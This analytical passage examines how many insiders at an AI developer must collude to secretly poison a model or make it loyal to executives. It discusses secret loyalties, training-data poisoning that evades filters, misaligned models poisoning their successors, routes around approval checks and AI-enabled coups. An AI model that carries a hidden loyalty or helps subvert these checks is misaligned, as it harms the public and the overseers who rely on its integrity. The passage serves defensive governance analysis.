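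In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) treats the "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, alongside theft. The word "unauthorized" could cause difficulty, because if Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev poison a model using only permissions they hold, each step is authorised. Similarly, *AI Integrity* notes that the main US federal computer-crime statute is untested against employees who subvert a model through legitimate access.

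Other developers' public statements are harder to turn into a number. OpenAI says that its main repository does not contain model weights and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code repositories with strict access controls, which could mean one approver or five. Google's report that people remain involved in its AI research is no more specific. xAI promised in 2025 that nobody would be able to edit Grok's prompt without review, but a reviewer who works for the person making the edit would satisfy that promise.

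### RAND's security levels

The five levels in RAND's study are the nearest thing to a common scale for AI security. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them at leading AI companies, and ranked attackers by the resources they could bring to an operation. Each level describes the strongest attackers that a developer should probably be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
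| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies in their top-priority operations |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that leading AI companies are at about level 3. Level 3 covers insiders, but reaching it doesn't mean a company can stop an employee from corrupting a model, because RAND limited its study to the theft, copying or imitation of weights and explicitly excluded the integrity of models. A developer could reach level 3 by making it very hard for an employee to copy the weights while still letting that employee, acting alone, edit the training data.

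The levels also rank attackers by skill and money, not by how many insiders would have to cooperate, so a company might be able to keep out every foreign intelligence service and still depend on the honesty of one engineer.

Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework that defines levels for integrity, and called on NIST, the American standards agency, to write voluntary guidance. An integrity scale could borrow RAND's structure but would need requirements that protecting weights did not call for, such as a minimum number of people on each route into a model. Those requirements would also have to cover data collection. RAND focused on weights partly because developers often buy training data or take it from public sources, and so have less control over it.

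### The reports about OpenAI's security

In November 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had warned their leaders about security for years. AsiaOne carried the story as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which cites five people familiar with the matter. They said that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because OpenAI kept most of the code in one repository. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred spies, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

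The story followed the arrest in October of an OpenAI engineer, whom federal agents charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and states, and that its recent actions showed that the programme was working. One source said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

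These reports cover who has read access, and reading the code does not let anyone add or approve training data. An earlier incident, in July 2026, shows the difference. Researchers from the security company Hacktron took over an OpenAI employee's account and reached the main repository less than 72 hours after finding their first flaw. They opened one harmless request to change the code, then stopped and reported the problem to OpenAI, which confirmed a fix about 14 hours later.

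Hacktron's researchers proved that outsiders could submit a change in an OpenAI employee's name, but they did not test whether OpenAI's reviewers would have let a harmful change through. Plumb (2026) explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that a company can require reviews before a change takes effect, even when an account can read the whole repository. Permission to submit a change may therefore not be enough to get a harmful one through.

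### What an outsider can infer

When one employee secretly completes a route, the incident proves that the collusion threshold for that route was one on that day. A published policy cannot prove that a threshold is high. A rule that requires two signatures, for example, covers only one step, and an outsider does not know whether the second signer examines anything, who can overrule that person, or whether another route avoids the step.

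| Developer | Public evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | It accused one intern of disrupting a research project | One person could probably interfere with that project in 2024 |
| xAI | It said one employee got a prompt change past review | One person could make such a change in May 2025, though not keep it hidden |
| Anthropic | It requires two people to authorise access to weights | Copying weights by the normal procedure should take two people |
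| OpenAI | It reports strict controls on sensitive work, while sources describe wide access to code | No figure for any route |
| Google | It reports that people remain involved in AI research | No figure for any route |

The table is a poor basis for ranking the five companies. xAI and ByteDance appear in it because their incidents became public, and a developer with weaker checks and no known incident would look better. Anthropic's entry is more specific partly because the company has published more. None of these companies has released enough information to show whether its threshold for changing a model's goals is one person, three or ten.

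### How a developer could measure its own threshold

Unlike outsiders, a developer can list who holds which permissions by checking the live access systems for training data, filters, weights and prompts.

The list must include software accounts and AI agents. Erik Avakian, a security adviser whom Plumb quotes, recommends starting with the credential each agent uses. The company should establish which employee or account the credential represents, what it can read and write, and whether it can open change requests, alter automated processes or reach other systems. The company should map the access each agent effectively has rather than the access its owner assumes it has. The analyst then assigns each agent's permissions to the people who can instruct it, adds the reporting lines, and computes the smallest group for each route as before.

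The next step is to compare this count with records of who acted. Suppose the example developer's rules require a second person to approve each addition to its post-training data, and an analyst examines the 400 additions made in the last three months.

| What the records show | Additions | People who had to know |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague opened the data and approved it | 340 | 2 |
| A colleague approved it without opening it | 36 | 1 |
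| An agent that the author could instruct approved it | 18 | 1 |
| The author used an emergency bypass | 6 | 1 |

A conspirator would choose one of the last three methods, so this step adds nobody to the threshold unless someone follows up on such cases, even though the average of 1.85 people per addition sounds close to the rule. Even the 340 needed two people only if the colleague would have noticed tampering.

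Records can lower the count by revealing forgotten shortcuts, but they cannot raise it. Even if nobody used the emergency bypass last quarter, someone still could. The analyst should therefore keep every permission in the calculation, whether or not anyone has used it.

The most direct test is to authorise a few employees to attempt a harmless change and see whether anyone else notices. Suppose the count for route B is three. The developer could run the exercise twice:

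1. Emil and Goran try to swap the weights without Farah. If they succeed and nobody notices, the threshold is at most two and the count was too high.
2. Emil, Farah and Goran try together. If a fourth employee notices and reports them, that group of three is not enough, and the count may have been too low.

The change has to look suspicious but have harmless effects. If the team taught a model to mention daffodils, a reviewer might see the examples and reasonably ignore them, and the company would learn little about its defences against disloyalty. It would be better to teach loyalty to an invented politician, in a copy of the model that never reaches customers. The copy must go through the same approvals as a real release, because staff who know they are handling a test model may be less careful.

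A few people who hold none of the route's permissions and run none of its checks should know about the exercise so that they can stop it. Before the exercise begins, they should store a signed description of the plan, to protect the team from punishment and to prevent real conspirators from claiming afterwards that they were only running a test. The description should list every file the team intends to plant so that the company can remove them all.

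The team should also count a change as noticed only if a report of it reaches somebody outside the team before a deadline fixed in advance. If a colleague asks Emil about the odd file and accepts his excuse, the change counts as unnoticed.

One failed attempt is weak evidence of safety. If pairs of employees try ten times and other staff catch them every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at a 95 per cent confidence level. That limit falls to about 10 per cent after 30 failures and 5 per cent after 59. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but staff will probably be more alert after the first exercise. A real conspirator can wait until they relax.

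The exercise also cannot measure whether employees would refuse to join a plot, because those taking part have permission. A company could test this by having someone pretend to recruit a colleague, but staff who learned of the test might stop trusting one another and dismiss a real attempt as another test. Asking employees whether they know where to report such an attempt would provide less information, but with much less risk of these harms.

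*AI Integrity* proposes that American intelligence agencies test developers' infrastructure and that private security companies try to poison leading models. These tests would show how far an attacker could get from outside. The staff exercise comes closer to measuring the collusion threshold because it begins with the permissions that real employees hold.

### How the number could be gamed

If regulators or customers began to judge developers by their collusion thresholds, the easiest way to raise the reported figure would be to add signers who provide no real check. The example developer could require two more people to sign each release on route B and one more to sign each training run on route A. If these people only confirmed that the earlier signatures were present, both routes would formally require five people, but three conspirators could still swap the weights.

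There are less obvious methods. Each of the following would make the example developer report a higher threshold than its true figure of three.

| What the developer does | Reported threshold | True threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Adds signers who check only for earlier signatures, on both routes | 5 | 3 |
| Leaves route B off its list | 4 | 3 |
| Counts an agent that Emil can instruct as a new approver on route B | 4 | 3 |
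| Splits Emil's step in two and gives the second half to someone who presses a button when asked | 4 | 3 |

A developer might do any of these in good faith. An extra signature looks like caution, and a manager who splits a task may believe the second employee will pay attention. But extra signatures delay releases, which gives staff a reason to look for shortcuts.

Records of rejections can help identify empty signatures. An approver who has never queried any of 1,000 releases may be checking nothing, or may have had nothing to object to. The developer can test which is true by planting faults for the approver to find. If the count included only approvers who passed such a test, the developer would gain more from giving Farah the time and tools to examine the weights than from hiring two people to sign after her.

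The choice of tests is open to the same manipulation. A company that wants a good result can have an inexperienced pair try its best-defended route, then report that staff caught them. To prevent this, somebody who gains nothing from a high figure should choose the route and the team. The company should also publish how many exercises it ran and how many were noticed, since a company that reports only its successes could be hiding a much larger number of failures.

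## What threshold would be enough against a leadership faction

Suppose five executives at the example developer want its next model to be secretly loyal to them. Each can direct or replace ten employees who hold permissions, so the executives and their staff form a leadership faction of 55 people. A rule that only counts people would therefore have to require at least 56 on every route to ensure that the faction needs outside help.

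No developer could work under such a rule. A route cannot require more people than it has permissions, and route B, in which conspirators swap the model's weights after the audit, has only three. The developer would have to split route B into 56 steps and give each step to a different person. Even then, the executives could defeat the rule if each of them hired two more people and gave them permissions. The faction would then have 65 members, and the threshold would have to rise to 66.

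The developer could instead keep the usual three people and add one whom the executives cannot instruct, replace in time or deceive.

| Rule for route B | Steps | Can the faction of 55 complete it alone? | Can it do so after hiring ten more people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three people | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| At least 56 people | 56 | No | Yes |
| Three people, and one whom the executives do not control | 4 | No | No |

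### Why leaders are harder to stop than other insiders

An engineer who wants to corrupt a model has to get past checks that somebody else runs, but an executive may be in charge of those checks. *AI Integrity* predicts that the temptation will be greatest after a sudden jump in capability, for instance if AI systems start improving themselves before the company has adapted its rules. A chief executive or chief technology officer could then use a secretly loyal system to influence public debate and government policy, or to serve their own interests in other ways. Besides Volkswagen, Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos and Enron as companies where leaders had a lot of power and almost no accountability.

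However, they consider foreign states the most likely attackers, not leaders, and rate insiders of all ranks as moderately likely. They also point out that junior engineers work directly on training and attract less attention than executives. If Petra, the chief executive, suddenly asked for her own access to the weight store, people would talk. She would do better to have Emil make the change, so at least one employee has to obey her.

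Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups ranks leaders first because AI workers may remove that difficulty. Neither ranking is based on a count of real attempts, and the two papers are partly about different stages of AI development. A rule based on headcount also becomes harder to apply as AI agents take over more of the work. If agents replaced all 50 of the executives' staff, the faction would shrink to five people but could still do everything it could do before, and the route might no longer include 56 people.

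### Someone the faction cannot instruct, replace or deceive

Suppose the developer gives a release key to Ruth, who works for an outside organisation, and the developer's servers will not run a new model without her approval. Ruth is outside the faction only if she passes three tests.

The executives must be unable to give Ruth orders or affect her pay and career. The same test, which the command graph applies to employees, also applies to Ruth's employer. If the developer supplies most of that employer's income, Petra may be able to get Ruth moved to other work with a phone call.

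The executives must also be unable to replace her before their plan succeeds. If the developer can end her contract with a month's notice and the next model is due in three months, the executives can wait for a more cooperative successor. A longer notice period helps only if the plan can't be delayed, so someone who would object to the dismissal must also learn of it.

Finally, Ruth must see enough to notice the change. Comparing hashes on her own computer would reveal swapped weights on route B, but not poisoned post-training data on route A. She would unknowingly approve a model corrupted through route A, so the executives would need no outside help. She or another independent person also has to examine the training data to close both routes.

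Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems that misbehave on their own. Outside testers used to receive only the finished model, often shortly before release. By then, a misaligned model could have been at work inside the company for some time and might have tried to poison its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testers can't check these by questioning the model.

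### Stating the rule formally

The *k*-of-*n* policy from computer security treats all employees alike, so it cannot express a requirement about Ruth. *Beyond Separation of Duty* (Li, Wang and Tripunitara, 2005) introduced a notation that covers people's qualifications as well as the number of people. *Direct Static Enforcement of High-Level Security Policies* (Wang and Li) uses an extended version that can also require somebody from outside a named group.

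Their policies have the form sp⟨P, φ⟩, where P is the set of permissions a task requires and φ describes the people who must take part. A company satisfies the policy if every group that holds all the permissions in P includes people who meet the description φ. Four symbols are enough for this example:

- All stands for any one person.
- ¬F stands for any one person outside the set F.
- ⊗ joins two requirements that different people must meet.
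- ⊙ joins two requirements that the same person may meet.

If F is the leadership faction and R is a route, the developer wants this policy to hold for every R:

sp⟨R, ¬F ⊗ All ⊗ All⟩

The policy requires at least three people, one of whom must be outside the faction. Requiring three people protects against ordinary employees, and the requirement for an outsider protects against the leaders. The policy does not specify which step the outsider performs, so the developer could have Ruth hold a release key or run the integrity check in Goran's place.

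The choice between ⊗ and ⊙ can greatly change how many people a rule requires. In one of the 2005 paper's examples, a company issues a cheque only if two clerks prepare it and its approvers have a combined weight of three, where a manager has a weight of two and a supervisor one. Two clerks and three supervisors could do this as a group of five. But the rule joins preparing and approving with ⊙, which lets the same people do both, so two people who are each a manager and a clerk are enough. An analyst should work out the smallest group that can meet a rule before judging how strict it is.

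Checking these policies is hard in general, and in the worst case probably even harder than checking a simple headcount. The part about leaders is easier to check, because every group that can complete the route includes an outsider exactly when the faction, F, cannot complete it alone. The analyst only has to pool the permissions of everyone in F and see whether any permission the route requires is missing. When route B requires Ruth's key, the pool lacks that one permission, so the faction cannot complete the route alone.

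This quick check works only if F includes everyone the executives can direct or replace, and the pool includes every permission they could grant themselves and every approval they could obtain with false evidence. Defining outsiders by who controls them is also safer than defining them by job title. If the policy required "an independent reviewer" and Petra decided who held that title, she could give it to someone on Hana's team.

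Ruth might also join the plot, so a developer may want protection against several different groups. In the late 1990s, the cryptographers Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer developed a general way to describe such groups while studying how people who do not trust one another can compute something together. They replaced the usual limit on the number of corrupt participants with an adversary structure, a list of every group that might be corrupt. If a group is on the list, so is every smaller group within it, so a developer only needs to write down the groups that are not contained in a larger one.

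A headcount threshold is an adversary structure that lists every group below a certain size. If a company with 2,000 employees used a threshold of 56 people to protect against its executives, it would have to guard against all of the roughly 10¹⁰⁸ possible groups of 55. Almost none of those groups have any reason to act together. A more selective adversary structure lets the company concentrate on the few that might.

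Suppose the developer gives a second independent key to Samir, an internal auditor whom the executives cannot dismiss. Route B now needs Emil, Farah, Goran, Ruth and Samir.

| Group that might be corrupt | Permissions it lacks on route B |
|---|---|
| Any two of the five people on the route, acting without their managers | Three |
| The executives and everyone they direct | Ruth's and Samir's |
| The executives and Ruth's organisation | Samir's |
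| The executives and Samir | Ruth's |
| The executives, Ruth's organisation and Samir | None |

On this route, the developer is safe from the first four groups, but it has to either accept the risk from the fifth or add a third independent person.

### What nuclear weapons rules do and do not prevent

The two-person rule for American missile crews shows that an organisation can have a good safeguard at one level and none at the level above. No crew member can launch a missile alone, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. The crew's job is to confirm that the order is genuine, so a genuine order passes even if the decision behind it is terrible. The threshold is therefore two for a launch that starts with the crew, but one for a launch that starts with the president, unless somebody disobeys.

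Many AI developers probably have the same gap. Farah and Goran may reliably stop Emil from swapping the weights on his own, yet carry out the swap together when Petra orders it through the proper channels. One reason to give a president this power is that a nuclear attack might leave only minutes to respond. Releasing a new AI model is rarely that urgent, so a developer has less excuse for exempting its chief executive from the rule.

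Forethought proposes rules for future autonomous weapons that would also bind the people at the top. Small groups of weapons could each answer to a different officer, so that a commander could use large numbers of them only through human subordinates. Alternatively, large groups of weapons could require orders from several senior people, with more needed for bigger changes of objective, and a court could veto unlawful orders. Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch under human control that does not depend on the AI model's judgement. An AI developer could give Ruth a similar switch for its own models, which would let her stop a disloyal model after its release but not change any model.

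American regulators specify the attackers that a nuclear plant must be able to withstand, including attackers with help from an insider, so operators cannot assume that all their staff are honest. An adversary structure could do the same for AI developers, but someone other than the executives should write it, because it should include the executives as possible attackers.

### Safeguards that Forethought proposes

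Forethought's paper has the most developed set of proposals against company leaders. It says that security must hold against even the most senior insiders, and recommends four ways to make secret loyalties harder to insert:

- Different human teams should control different stages of development, even after AI can do all the work.
- Several people should review all the code used to develop a model.
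- Access controls should prevent anyone from tampering with the development process or the weights.
- Staff should record the model's hash immediately after training, store it in several safe places and check it regularly.

These measures would raise the threshold against Emil or Ana, but they have no effect against Petra if she controls all the teams, reviewers and safe places. Keeping one copy of the hash with Ruth would do more than keeping five in the company's buildings.

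Other proposals involve people outside the faction. Auditors would get access to the model's internal workings, its training data, the training code and the code's full change history. The paper recommends independent auditors. As a fallback for companies that will not give outsiders full access, it suggests that an internal team examine everything while the outsiders see less. This compromise works badly against leaders, because the people with full access are the ones leaders control most easily.

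The proposals would also have developers share information about what their models can do, how they use them and how much computing power they devote to each purpose. Where this is too sensitive to publish, the recipients would include many employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies. AI systems would alert independent people if anyone asked for help with a coup. If Petra told her agents to build a secret loyalty, the agents would alert Ruth, so no employee would have to risk doing it.

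Technical staff routinely fine-tune models for research, and fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. The paper acknowledges that restricting fine-tuning enough to stop a determined executive could also stop legitimate work, and it calls for more research on the problem.

### Who could fill the independent role

The person the faction needs but does not control could come from a board committee, internal audit, a government body or an outside assessor. These options differ in whether they can block a release, who can remove them and what they see.

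A board of directors can normally dismiss the chief executive, which no other group inside a company can do. A committee of the board could hold a release key if the company's rules gave it one. But directors meet only occasionally and mostly see what managers show them, so they are easy to deceive. Dismissing an executive can also fail. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he returned within days. Three of the four directors behind the decision left the board.

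An internal auditor such as Samir could check the training data and access records every day, but his job would need protection. Suppose only a committee of five directors can dismiss him, by majority vote. The executives would then need the cooperation of either Samir or three directors. If two of the executives also sit on the committee, they need only one more director, so the committee should exclude executives. It should also set his pay and budget, because otherwise the executives could leave him in his post without the staff to do anything.

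A government body has the strongest claim to independence from the company because the executives cannot dismiss it. Forethought suggests that contracts could let governments veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments, and that regulations could require approval for some of them. The body would need enough expertise to recognise tampering and a legal right to see the evidence. It would not help against a plot that included the government. Forethought's paper counts heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, so in the worst case a body that answers only to the head of state would count as part of the same faction as the executives. To guard against that case, the information would also have to reach courts or opposition legislators.

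Outside assessors are the only candidates with published recent terms at leading developers.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow assessors to do

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. It said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

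*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and office space, and that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. The company cannot veto their reports, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

That is a formal improvement on the conditions that *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes for an earlier METR review. Anthropic could veto publication of that review or remove any passage, though it did neither, and the reviewers worked only from the company's own internal report.

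The company redacted key evidence from METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up its research, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined to provide the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026). An elected body therefore had to rely on METR's word for conclusions that Anthropic itself called serious.

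These limits matter less for a collusion threshold than for public accountability. If METR's staff found a secret loyalty, it would no longer be covert, even if Anthropic removed the evidence from their report. The executives would have to recruit the evaluators, deceive them or get rid of them. But METR can only investigate and publish, and a report does not stop a release unless someone with authority acts on it.

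OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations.

| Organisation | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of training with rewards | One selected training run in the first phase |
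| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests reveal behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly is an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will share its findings with the public as well as with the company. All four organisations are studying how models behave or how well OpenAI would notice misbehaviour. They might come across a secret loyalty, but none of them has been assigned to look for tampering by staff.

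One of Apollo's terms would limit what it could publish if leaders were the suspects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose the example developer had the same rule, and Farah told an assessor that Hana had ordered her to approve altered weights. The assessor would need confirmation from a company whose leaders might be behind the order. If the leaders refused, the assessor could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not publish Farah's account unless other evidence established it.

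OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the promise, but welcomes it as a voluntary step with credible partners.

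The short terms are another weakness, because executives who wanted to corrupt a model could wait six weeks or four months for the assessors to leave before starting.

| Candidate | Can it block a release? | Who can remove it? | What does it see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | If the company's rules say so | Shareholders or the rest of the board | Mostly what managers provide |
| Protected internal auditor | If given a required key | The board committee | Potentially everything, every day |
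| Government body | If the law or a contract says so | The government or legislature | Whatever it has a legal right to demand |
| METR at Anthropic | No, it reports | Anthropic, by ending the arrangement | Much of what an employee sees |
| Assessors at OpenAI | No, they report | The agreements cover limited pilots | Material within an agreed scope |

A developer's best arrangement would probably combine several of these. Samir could hold a key and examine the data daily, the board committee could protect his job, and outside assessors could check his work and hear about any attempt to remove him.

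### Whether outsiders would stay independent

Before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do what was being asked of it, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would normally be considered unfit to audit it.

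The objection is a good reason not to rely on one organisation. But adding a second gives little protection if the same funder or circle of friends could compromise both, just as an extra signature gives little protection against a faction. The developer would gain more by choosing people with different employers, funders and professional backgrounds, even if some knew less about AI.

Rules about shares and income, like Anthropic's, deal with only part of this problem, because friendship and shared beliefs can influence an assessor who has no financial interest. OpenAI's protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period can stop a company from rewarding an assessor with a job straight after a favourable report, which is the kind of hidden payment described in Tirole's model.

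### Whether vetoes would delay safety fixes

Requiring several people to approve a release can also delay a good one, because any of them may be unavailable. Suppose a model starts giving users dangerous instructions on a Sunday, and the developer needs both Ruth and Samir to approve a corrected version. If each is available 95 per cent of the time and absences are unrelated, both are available only about 90 per cent of the time. Giving each a deputy who is available just as often raises the chance of getting both approvals to 99.5 per cent, but it also gives the executives twice as many people they could try to recruit.

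Many urgent fixes need not be subject to a veto. Staff could be allowed to take a model offline, or restore the last version that Ruth and Samir approved, without asking either of them. This permission would be limited, like the one that would have been enough for Emil on call.

A fix that needs new weights or a new system prompt is more difficult. The developer could allow an emergency release that expires after three days unless both approvers accept it, and send them a full record immediately. The executives could abuse this by declaring a false emergency, so the analyst has to count it as another route they could take. The developer could also forbid using an emergency version to train or supervise other models, since a disloyal model could otherwise pass its disloyalty on to them within the three days. The developer has to weigh the remaining risk against the harm of leaving a dangerous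 fault in place.

### Whether leaders could remove the safeguards

The executives might abolish Ruth's role instead of trying to get past her. They could end her organisation's contract, rewrite the release policy or have Yusuf, who runs the access system, delete the requirement for her key. An analyst should treat each of these as a separate route and ask, as with any other route, whether the faction can complete it alone. A program that checks each proposed change to permissions against the policy helps only if the executives can neither switch it off nor edit the policy.

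Another internal rule could protect that program, but the executives might then change that rule. Further internal rules never quite solve this problem, so the protection must eventually depend on someone outside, such as a government that has a contract with the company or a court that can enforce a law.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but gives several reasons to adopt them anyway. If a safeguard is written into a contract, one side cannot change it alone. Other powerful people would lose information or influence if safeguards disappeared, so they have a reason to resist. Leaders will also find it harder to justify removing a measure that barely reduces productivity, which is a reason to make safeguards efficient before anyone wants to remove them.

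The paper's most persuasive argument is that a safeguard leaders could remove with effort would still stop those who might seize power if an easy opportunity arose but would never set out to create one, because they would have to begin by doing something that looked suspicious. The safeguard would do much less against a leader who had planned to seize power from the start. The paper also argues that leaders all benefit from rules against seizing power while they do not yet know which of them will have the chance. That argument is strongest while several developers are closely matched, and it is weaker for any leader who expects to win.

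Removing a safeguard should therefore at least be slow and public. If ending Ruth's contract took six months and the developer had to announce it on the first day, the executives would lose the secrecy they needed. Their plan might still succeed if nobody responded to the announcement.

### How many outsiders would be enough

If the executives can corrupt at most *c* independent institutions, every route needs at least *c* + 1 of them. One institution is enough if it is certain to stay honest. If any one of them might be corrupt, the developer needs two, as with Ruth's organisation and Samir.

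Adding the two keys would give the example developer a threshold of three against its own leaders. Petra can direct Emil, Farah and Goran, so the smallest group that could complete route B would be Petra, Ruth and Samir. Without the keys, Petra alone would be enough. The threshold of three protects the company from its leaders only because Ruth and Samir do not answer to Petra.

This answer holds under five assumptions:

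1. The analyst has found every route, including emergency releases and changes to the rules.
2. Nobody counted as an outsider secretly answers to the executives or relies on evidence they can alter.
3. Each outsider would recognise the tampering and either block the release or alert someone who could.
4. The executives cannot remove an outsider before their plan succeeds without alerting people who would intervene.
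5. No more than one of the two institutions is corrupt, and nothing is likely to corrupt both together.

The third assumption is the most doubtful on technical grounds. Ruth and Samir could both read every training example and still miss data like that of Draganov and colleagues, which looked harmless and got past every filter the researchers tried. The executives would then need neither Ruth nor Samir, and the threshold would fall back to one. The fourth assumption is at least as uncertain at Anthropic and OpenAI, because the assessors are there by agreement with the companies whose leaders they would have to expose.
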